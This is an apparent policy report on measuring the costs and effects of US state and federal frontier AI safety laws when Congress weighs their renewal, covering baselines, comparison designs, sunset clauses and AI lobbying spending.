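Before the law passed, a developer might already have published a safety framework and employed 60 safety staff at $500,000 each, or $30 million a year. Once the law applies, it spends $1.5 million a year on three new staff to prepare reports and deal with the auditor, $1 million on the auditor, and $500,000 on lawyers and the time engineers spend answering questions. The marginal compliance cost is $3 million a year, although the developer could truthfully tell Congress that it spends $33 million a year on activities the law covers.

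The rule's cost is the difference between what the developer spent this year and what it would have spent without the rule, so subtracting the previous year's spending can give the wrong answer. If competition would have led the developer to cut ten safety staff, but the duty to follow its framework prevented that, their $5 million in salaries is also a cost of the rule. The $1.5 million for report writers is not a cost of the rule if big customers would have demanded the same reports anyway.

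That $5 million would also be evidence that the rule works, since it pays for safety staff the company would otherwise have let go. Advocates sometimes overlook this link between cost and effect. Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, argued that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). If so, the law costs the leading companies little but also changes little about what they do. Its value would come mainly from making other developers catch up and stopping the leaders from weakening their safety practices.

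Voluntary promises are an unreliable baseline for measuring what the rules cost. The New York State Legislature found in the RAISE Act amendments that the major developers already publish frameworks, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether companies follow them. If a company had promised tests but wasn't running them, the cost of starting them counts as a cost of the rule.

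For a federal renewal, the baseline also includes state law. If $2.5 million of the developer's $3 million paid for work that California, New York and Illinois would require anyway, renewing the federal duties would add only $500,000. But if federal law would still preempt those state requirements after the federal duties expired, letting the duties lapse would save the full $3 million.

### The estimates that exist

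Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law or either federal proposal would cost developers. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a committee approves it, and no committee has approved the FRONTIER Act.

The most detailed estimate for similar duties is European. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) examined the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose AI models while negotiators were still working on the AI Act. The nonprofit combined public salary data, the cost of similar checks in other industries, and interviews with experts at AI companies and outside evaluators. It counted only work that the rules would add. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated:

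- €644,000 for five extra staff to test the model for a little over five months.
- €410,000 for outside evaluation.
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion it would cost to build such a model. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the share rises to 1.34%.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules than negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure, and its main text names no funder. Some of its assumptions raise the figure, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation that the developer has to repeat. Another lowers the percentage by charging the whole purchase of chips to one model, although a company can reuse them for the next. If only a quarter of the hardware bill were counted, the share for the largest model would be about 0.26%, which is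 still small.

The bigger problem is that the estimate covers a draft, and no comparable figure seems to exist for the final EU duties. The EU later issued a voluntary code of practice for complying with them. Officials say following it may lower administrative costs, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Meta declined to sign the code, while Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow it.

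The closest official US estimate comes from a 2024 Commerce Department proposal that developers of the most powerful models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, describes the estimate and the objections to it. The department expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each, or 1,000 hours each if only five companies had to report. At $100 an hour, roughly a lawyer's wage in a California study that Rinehart cites, each company would pay $33,000 to $100,000 a year.

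Three industry groups said this was far too low. Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year. Claude answered 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. He ran the same exercise on two California privacy rules and took the overall results as a sign that official estimates are too low. But for the federal rule, ChatGPT's answer was below the official figure and Grok's was close to it, and none of the answers were based on a company's time sheets.

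Official estimates of paperwork burdens are sometimes far too low or far too high. In a 2018 review that Rinehart cites, GAO found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. That version of the bill would have had the department receive incident reports. The final law gave the job to Cal OES, but the last analysis before passage repeated the old figures and gave no estimate for Cal OES. The only published estimate for SB 53 therefore covers an earlier version of the bill.

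| Rule | Estimated cost to developers | Estimated cost to government |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None found | $2 million a year after the first, for an earlier version |
| New York RAISE Act | None found | None found; large developers pay the oversight office's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | None found | None found |
| Great American AI Act | None found | $100 million a year authorized for all of CAISI's work |
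| FRONTIER Act | None found | None found |
| EU draft rules (The Future Society) | 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each model | Not estimated |
| 2024 US reporting proposal (Commerce Department) | 5,000 hours a year in total | None found |

### Audit fees, public offices and secrets

Illinois's audits haven't started, so there is no market price for one. The budget of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing but doesn't do audits itself, gives a rough guide. AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, a team of six auditors working for four months would cost about $930,000.

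Auditors also need computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free. An audit with that much computing would cost around $1.3 million. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act might pay about $4 million a year for one compliance audit and two adequacy assessments, though the real figure could easily be half or double that.

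Early audit fees will also be a poor guide to later ones, because few firms are ready to do audits. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give what the state Assembly's analysis called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Illinois requires them two years sooner, from 2028.

Developers seem to mind audits more than publishing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how New York legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and how California legislators added it to SB 53 and then removed it. We can't tell from that resistance whether companies feared the fees, the disruption or the findings.

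New York makes large developers pay a share of its oversight office's costs. If the office cost $2 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. Adding the office's budget to the developers' expenses would count the same money twice. The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Taxpayers will presumably pay for the unit, since the charge on developers covers only the costs of the department that houses the office.

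Encode (2025), another co-sponsor of SB 53, argued that penalties would more than cover California's cost of enforcing the law. But the state would collect penalties only if it won cases, and it would collect very little if companies obeyed the law.

The harm from disclosing secrets is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on a leak that may never happen. If three states and a federal agency each held sensitive files with an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). To limit the damage, New York lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the June draft would let them impose reasonable security rules on auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The best evidence for a renewal decision would be a list of leaks that investigators had traced to the law's reports or audits, including what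 each one exposed.

### How forecasts compare with actual costs

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules, with later cost figures. They counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the later figure. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

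The same paper found that the environmental and workplace safety agencies had underestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, about as often as they had overestimated it. Total costs came in lower largely because the rules had reached fewer polluters than expected or because some firms hadn't complied, and in those cases the benefits were probably smaller too. This weakens the common claim that the result proves regulation turns out cheaper than expected. Unit costs did, however, come in consistently below forecast for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which reward firms for finding cheaper methods.

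A later review by the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. Of 47 rules, agencies had overestimated the costs of about a third and underestimated those of about a quarter. Both studies could include only rules that someone had later examined, and most of the forecasts came from regulators, so neither shows how far Congress should discount a forecast from industry.

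Frontier rules have more in common with financial reporting rules than with pollution controls, and the best-known cost forecast for financial reporting rules was much too low. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated the cost at $91,000 per company, excluding the auditor's fee. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance officers, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million.

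The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the survey included audit fees and came from a group with a stake in the issue, but the gap is too wide for those differences to easily explain. Costs later fell. Companies in an SEC survey published in 2009 reported an average of $2.87 million before regulators simplified the requirements in 2007 and $2.33 million afterwards. Legislators voting on renewal would have overestimated the long-run burden if they had relied on first-year costs, and underestimated it by more than half if they had relied on the original forecast.

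### Why companies' figures mislead, and how to check them

A company that opposes a rule can overstate the rule's cost by counting its whole safety team, as the developer with 60 safety staff could. One that supports a rule may understate the cost, perhaps because it expects the rule to burden smaller rivals more. Accounts can also miss staff time that nobody bills for. If ten researchers each spend two weeks answering an auditor's questions, the company loses about five months of one researcher's work, possibly work on safety. And when a single test serves product quality, EU law and an American safety framework, any division of its cost among the three is partly arbitrary.

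Congress could reduce these problems by requiring every covered developer to file the same cost return each year. The Dutch government developed a simple method for this, the Standard Cost Model, which several European countries adopted. It multiplies the hours a task takes by the hourly cost of the staff and by the number of times a year they do it. For each duty in an AI law, the return would add:

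- Payments to auditors and lawyers.
- Computing, including any that the developer gave away, valued at what it cost to provide.
- Days that a finished model waited only because of the duty.
- What the developer would have spent anyway, with dated evidence such as a budget approved before the law passed.

GAO could then pick one entry from each developer at random and compare it with payroll records, invoices and release schedules. If the chosen entries total $10 million in added costs and GAO can confirm $6 million, five entries would be too few to justify cutting every claim by 40%, but they would show members of Congress which kinds of claim to distrust. Each developer would also know that any of its entries could be checked next. The first return should cover the year before the duties begin, to provide a baseline.

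### The case that the real costs are much larger

The rules' direct financial costs probably come to a few million dollars a year for each large developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or about $4 million every half hour. High revenue doesn't mean spare cash, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but a few million dollars a year is small compared with that loss too.

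Critics' best argument is that the rules could also cost companies sales by delaying new models. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, or about $9 million a day, a two-week delay would cost about $130 million in sales. That is more than 30 times the invoices. The company would save the cost of serving those customers, and some would buy later, but the loss could still be far larger than all the audit fees combined.

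The current duties give developers little reason to delay a release, which weakens this argument. New York lets a developer publish its model report on the day of release, and accepts a system card (the technical document developers already publish with a model) if it contains the required information. None of the three state laws requires a regulator's permission to release a model, and the yearly audits in Illinois aren't tied to releases. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, but only over an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case the delay would be intentional. There seems to be no public record of a frontier transparency law delaying a release.

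Reviewers also need to identify what caused each delay. On June 12, 2026, the federal government blocked people who aren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, according to CSIS. That restriction came from an export control directive, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to a transparency law.

Even a real delay may hurt the country less than the developer. If customers use a rival's model for two weeks, that rival gains much of what the developer loses. Competition with China is a more serious concern, since Chinese developers would probably not have to wait. But at Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year, a two-week delay would hold back the best available American model by about half a point. The lag wouldn't grow with each release unless it slowed work on the next model, and a developer can usually keep using a model internally while it waits. In September, executives of several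 major AI companies called for an industrywide slowdown, according to Spangler, which suggests that some of them are mainly worried about slowing down while their rivals don't.

Another part of the case is that state duties overlap. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Lawyers disagree about how much the laws conflict. Skadden calls them part of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise says companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states.

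The cost depends heavily on how much the states' rules overlap. If complying with the first state's law costs $2 million a year and 90% of that work also satisfies the other two, complying with all three costs $2.4 million a year instead of $6 million. New York's office can also reduce duplicate reporting by accepting an incident report filed under an equivalent federal rule, as long as the developer sends the state a copy. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

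The overlap between New York's and California's rules could shrink, however, without a vote in either legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's regulator can write broad new rules, while California's can't. New York already requires large developers to register and pay the costs of the regulator's office, and Michigan and Massachusetts are considering their own bills. A renewal file should include a count of the duties that exist in only one state and a separate estimate of what they cost.

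The third concern is that the rules will deter new competitors, because much of the cost is fixed. A bill of $4 million a year is about 0.006% of annual revenue for a company that earns $17 billion a quarter, but 0.8% for one that earns $500 million a year. The Future Society's figures show that building a model with 10^26 operations takes about 33 times as much investment as building one with 10^24, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much.

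Brookings reports a related worry, that companies will stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties. This happens with other rules. French firms take on extra labor obligations at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many stop at 49. Regulation can also keep products off the market. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's 2018 privacy law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

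The privacy law covered almost anyone who handled personal data, including hobbyists, whereas frontier rules apply only to developers that can afford a very large training run. A start-up that can raise the €2 billion in The Future Society's estimate can probably also cover another $4 million. Companies that only build products on someone else's model aren't frontier developers under New York's law.

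That reply will weaken as computing gets cheaper, because much smaller companies will be able to train a model with 10^26 operations. The state laws would require each of them to publish model reports and report incidents whatever its revenue, and to take on the heavier duties once its revenue reached $500 million. So few companies are near either threshold today that CAISI could interview all of them each year about whether the rules had changed their plans. It should also ask investors about companies they decided not to fund, since developers that never started won't have reported any costs.

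## What comparisons between developers, states and years can show

Suppose a developer fixed 50% of its known safety weaknesses within 90 days in 2026 and 80% in 2028, after the rules took effect. The improvement may have come from the audits, or from a new head of security, a large customer's demand, or AI tools that write fixes faster. Incident reports, audits and tests can record the change, but not what the developer would have done without the rules. Researchers can estimate that from the developer's record in another period or from another company's record.

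### Three designs

A before-and-after comparison uses developers' earlier conduct to estimate what they would have done without the rule. It needs only one group of companies and records of their past conduct, but it cannot separate the rule's effects from those of other changes over the same period. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication to their safety frameworks during 2025, before any US law required a framework. A study that compared early 2025 with late 2026 would wrongly count those sections as effects of California's law.

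Comparing covered with uncovered developers in the same year controls for anything that affects both groups equally, such as better repair tools. But lawmakers chose the covered developers because they are large. Large developers have more safety staff, so they might look better even if the law had no effect.

Researchers can also compare companies just above a threshold with companies just below it. A developer with $510 million in revenue is probably much like one with $490 million, so if only the larger one has to publish a framework, the duty is a likely cause of any difference in their conduct. The comparison works badly if companies keep their revenue down to avoid the duty, and it requires enough companies near the threshold.

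### A worked example

A method called difference-in-differences compares the before-and-after change in a group covered by the rules with the change in an uncovered group. The invented figures below show the share of known weaknesses that each group fixed within 90 days.

| Group (invented figures) | 2026, before the rule | 2028, after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
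| Uncovered developers | 40% | 60% | +20 points |

A before-and-after study of the covered developers would estimate the rule's effect at 30 points, and a comparison of covered and uncovered developers in 2028 would estimate it at 20. Difference-in-differences subtracts the uncovered group's gain from the covered group's gain, which gives an estimate of 10 points.

That estimate is right only if the covered developers would also have gained 20 points without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but trends from earlier years can help test it. If the covered group had stayed ten points ahead since 2022, the assumption is plausible. If it had already been gaining five points more than the other group every two years, about half of the estimated effect probably comes from that older trend.

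Uncovered developers may also copy covered ones. Brookings expects some start-ups to voluntarily adopt the practices in California's law as investors and customers come to expect them. If copying accounted for eight of the uncovered group's 20 points, developers would have gained only 12 points without the rule. The rule's effect on the covered group would then be 18 points, rather than the estimated 10.

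### What the state start dates allow

States, which CSIS describes as test beds for AI policy, can show which laws a legislature can pass but are less useful for measuring what those laws do. The same few companies sell the same models everywhere, so there is no separate group of Texas developers to compare with Californian ones. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies count as large developers under California's law.

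The laws do start at different times, which allows researchers to study the duties that each one adds.

| Date | Main new duty | What researchers could compare |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | California requires frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Documents published before and after |
| January 1, 2027 | New York requires incident reports within 72 hours | Days between discovery and report |
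| January 1, 2028 | Illinois requires yearly compliance audits | Repair times and departures from frameworks |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice by the law firm Wiley, gives the New York date. The Illinois date is the most promising of the three because only Illinois requires audits, and by then large developers will have been subject to California's framework requirements for two years. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue could serve as the uncovered comparison group, if researchers can find enough of them and persuade them to share their records.

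But companies have known about the Illinois date since July 2026 and may fix problems during 2027 so that the first auditor finds fewer. A baseline taken in late 2027 would then miss part of the law's effect.

### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

Only one published study appears to compare developers' documents from before and after California's SB 53 took effect. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a material change as silent unless a reader of the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, could tell that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

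Silent changes made up 60% of material changes before January 1, 2026, and 67% afterwards. Zhu makes no causal claim because these figures cover only three revisions before that date and five after it.

The mix of companies also changed. Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later group, and OpenAI only in the earlier one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in both. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The coding is also open to question, because Claude models did the first round and nobody coded the changes independently of Zhu.

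Even a much larger study of silent changes would be a poor test of whether SB 53 works, because the law doesn't require developers to list their changes. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but it can justify a revision in general terms without mentioning each commitment it loosened. The FRONTIER Act also requires only a justification.

Zhu's research contains a better clue about the law's effect. The first version of Anthropic's separate compliance document dates from December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in nearly the same words as the statute. The timing and wording make it hard to think of another cause, although the law may have changed only what Anthropic promises and not how it tests its models.

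xAI met the law with the cursory framework that Bullock criticized, while its competitors typically publish more. All of them are under the same law, so the law can't explain why the others go further. It can't explain why xAI has a framework either, because xAI published its first draft in February 2025.

The law also didn't stop xAI from loosening its commitments. Zhu found 44 material changes in the company's June 2026 revision. Of these, 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, ten strengthened one and ten added something new. xAI published no account of that revision or any earlier one. The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is that SB 53 sets a low minimum, which the other developers exceed for their own reasons. The law's effect on them might become visible only if competition gave them a reason to publish less.

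The EU's code of practice allows a comparison between its signatories and Meta, which declined to sign. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed by August 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. When signatories update their frameworks, they must attach a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

In Zhu's data for 2026, 66% of the material changes made by three signatories of the code, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, were silent (89 of 134), compared with 67% for Meta, which did not sign (54 of 81). These figures exclude revisions for which Anthropic published a full markup, so they slightly overstate the signatories' share of silent changes. Apart from those markups, signing made no visible difference, but one company is a very weak comparison group, and Meta still has to comply with the EU's AI Act without the code.

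These studies compare documents, but a company can publish a good framework and ignore it. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitments, and possibly SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues more broadly that companies seem to set aside such promises when they conflict with releasing a model.

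Comparing the number of alleged breaches before and after SB 53 would probably mislead researchers. A breach can now lead to a fine, so watchdogs have more reason to look for breaches, and the count could rise even if companies were keeping more of their promises.

### Five companies in the top tier

The FRONTIER Act would create more variation, because a developer's duties depend on its size. A company that grows past a threshold after the duties have started would have 90 days to comply. Companies would therefore come under the rules at different times, and researchers could compare each newly covered company with itself before the rules applied and with companies still below that threshold.

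Roughly five developers would be in the top tier, which requires adequacy assessments, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Comparing companies just above and just below the tier's revenue threshold is unlikely to work, because the leaders are so far above it that a company just below it would be a different kind of business. The threshold is $5 billion over three years, and Anthropic earned more than three times that in a single quarter of 2026.

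Five companies are also too few for a study to detect most real effects reliably. Suppose the assessments raise each developer's chance of improving in a given year from 50% to 80%. Researchers usually look for a result that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time. To meet that standard, all five developers would have to improve, because four or more would do so by luck 19% of the time. But even with the assessments working, all five would improve only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the study would miss this large effect about two times out of three. With 20 developers, at least 15 would have to improve, and the study would detect the same effect about 80% of the time.

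Including developers not covered by the rules helps, but only if nearly all the covered developers improve more than the uncovered ones. Suppose researchers rank five covered and three uncovered developers by how much they improved. The covered developers would take the top five places by luck once in 56 times. If just one uncovered developer improved more than two of the covered ones, the study would fall short of the standard, because a result at least that favorable would occur by luck about 7% of the time.

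Counting more events at each company doesn't fully make up for having few companies. Zhu had 392 material changes to analyze, but they came from only eight revisions. Changes within a revision share the same writers and the same announcement, so Zhu's main test comparing kinds of announcement treated each revision as one unit. Congress would learn very little from a finding of "no detectable effect" across five companies, as with the assault weapons ban. Dated evidence from inside each company, such as an email delaying a release because of an assessor's warning, may be more convincing than any average.

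### The June 2026 export-control order

People deciding whether to renew the rules also need some idea of what the government would do without them. One example is the Commerce Department's export-control order of June 12, 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Bullock writes that, in practice, the order forced Anthropic to withdraw public access entirely. Access returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

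Bullock criticizes how the government made the order but takes no side on whether it was wise. Officials were apparently surprised, relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Commerce Secretary would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. Supporters of renewal could argue that if such a law lapsed, officials would go back to improvising.

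That argument applies only to a law with an emergency power. The June draft required transparency and audits but included no comparable power to suspend a model, so the Commerce Department could have issued the same order even if the draft had been in force. Better information might have made officials less likely to be surprised, but nobody can test that with one case.

The period after a lapse would also differ from June 2026. Officials would have several years of incident reports and audits, at least until the information became outdated, and developers might keep the staff and practices they had built up under the rules. State laws might also come back into force. California's law was already in force in June 2026, so the order illustrates a world without a federal statute, not one without any frontier rules.

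In an ordinary year, the government would more likely rely on voluntary cooperation. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Developers can stop cooperating, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK's institute first. A renewal file should describe these ordinary years as well as crises, because the June order is a fair example only of what could happen in a crisis after the rules lapse, and would mislead readers about the years between crises.

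Congress could get better evidence about the effects of a lapse if the Under Secretary raised the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which would release some companies from their duties. The U.S. House bill requires at least 180 days' notice for such a change. Researchers could then see whether the released companies kept updating their frameworks and hiring auditors. These smaller companies may respond differently from the leaders, but their behavior would show what some developers do when a duty ends.

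### What to plan before the duties start

Lawmakers can make comparisons much stronger by staggering start dates at random. If ten large developers needed compliance audits, a lottery could require five to hire an auditor within six months of enactment and the other five within a year. If every developer in the early group then improved more than every developer in the late group, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 252 possible draws would put those five companies in the early group. The bill already gives all large developers a year, so no company would go unchecked for longer than under the current text. The early group could fairly complain of unequal treatment, although the late group's advantage would last only six months.

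With five companies in the top tier, staggering the subjects of the assessments would make more sense. Each assessor could examine six areas in depth, such as cyber safeguards, biological safeguards and internal monitoring, in an order chosen by lottery. Researchers would then have 30 combinations of company and area, and could compare areas already examined with those not yet examined. The combinations wouldn't be fully independent, because a company that fixes its monitoring may improve other safeguards too. An assessor who sees signs of serious danger should be free to ignore the lottery.

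Someone also has to save earlier versions of developers' documents so that later versions can be compared with them. Zhu found nine framework files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label, and couldn't retrieve three other known versions. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance document, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. CAISI or a university could start with the 43 framework versions in Zhu's public collection and save each new document on the day it appears. Zhu also proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which would make later comparisons easier and more reliable.

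In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated 12 developers on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Scoring the current frameworks in the same way would show which areas have improved since then. This comparison could understate the effect of California's SB 53, because the governor signed it in September 2025 and some of the frameworks they rated may already have reflected it.

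Before they see any results, the evaluators should publish a plan that includes the outcomes they will measure, the comparison group and the smallest effect that would matter to Congress. Otherwise they could try a dozen comparisons and report the one that favors their side. They have about a year left to collect a baseline for Illinois's audits, but the baseline period for New York's 72-hour reports ends on December 31, 2026.

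## How to keep lobbying and single cases from deciding the vote

Baselines and comparisons help only if members of Congress use them. Members may instead be thinking about a campaign donor, a grievance against an agency, or an incident that was on the news that week. An expiry date can strengthen these influences, because everyone with a stake in the law knows when to apply pressure.

### What an expiry date does to bargaining

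Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if legislators do nothing. The difference is large because passing any bill takes a lot of time, votes and favors.

Temporary laws give legislators time to learn about a risk and lead lobbies to reveal more of what they know, according to Frank Fagan's book *Law and the Limits of Government*. This could happen because a trade group that tells a committee in 2027 that a rule will be ruinous has to explain to the same committee in 2029 what happened, provided someone has kept the forecast. An end date also lowers the stakes of the first vote, so opponents may accept for three years a rule they would fight if it were permanent. Legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who wrote a book on sunset clauses and experimental laws, thinks they suit fast-changing technology if lawmakers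 plan the evaluation at the start.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that most of these benefits never appear, because an end date restrains legislators only if they let it. Kysar argues that Congress uses end dates to get around its own budget rules, although in theory an end date on a tax cut makes Congress face the full cost at every renewal. *Lasting Legislation* recommends a presumption against temporary laws in most cases, partly because such laws make it hard to plan.

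Sunset provisions also keep lobbyists busy. Viswanathan (2007) argues in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* that uncertainty about whether a tax break will survive lets legislators extract benefits from the lobbyists who want it renewed. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. It renewed a wind power credit for one to three years at a time, although a wind farm can take three to seven years to develop.

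The same incentive would apply to AI. Suppose preemption of state law saves a developer $20 million a year, and a lobbying campaign would raise the chance of a three-year renewal from 50% to 60%. The campaign is worth up to $6 million to the developer (10% of the $60 million saved over three years), and a similar campaign would be worth as much at the next renewal vote. If preemption were permanent, the developer would have much less reason to keep spending after the first vote.

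Companies that use a tax break nearly always want it renewed, but an AI developer might want Congress to renew preemption and let the audits lapse, as the June draft would allow. If preemption lasted only as long as the duties, that developer would have to support renewing both to keep preemption.

Neither side of the academic debate over sunset clauses has much evidence. One of the main arguments for these clauses is that they make it easier to agree on a law, but Underhill and Ayres (2022) noted in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* that no earlier study had prospectively tested whether adding one changes people's support for a law. The participants in their own experiment were American adults, and members of Congress may respond differently because they bargain professionally.

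There is somewhat more evidence on what sunsets do once they exist. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a think tank's study of US states, found the most consistent gains where the end date applied to whole agencies, though their size varied a lot between states. Sunsets on individual rules helped only if legislators really reviewed the rules and the rules lapsed by default. States choose whether to have sunset laws, so some of the gains may reflect better-run states being more likely to adopt them. Sunsets also seem to work best when people believe the law could lapse, which is a problem for AI rules because a single determined senator can end a law that lapses easily.

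### The money around AI policy in 2026

*Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring. The count covers anyone whose filings mentioned AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles, including lobbyists for Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Probably only a small part of this lobbying concerns frontier safety.

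Estimates of spending on AI lobbying are less consistent. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. The two analyses can't have counted the same things, because a 36% rise implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, while Bloomberg Government gives $37.2 million as the record for any quarter through the end of that year.

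Companies' own filings are firmer evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. But each filing gives only a total and a list of issues, without the amount spent on each issue or the company's position, so readers can't work out from the filings what a developer spent for or against a renewal.

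Campaign money is easier to assign to a side. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

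The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

Some of the money in AI politics supports regulation, as the Bores race shows, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Corporate money far outweighs the rest, but some of it now supports rules too. In September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, perhaps because it expects to shape them.

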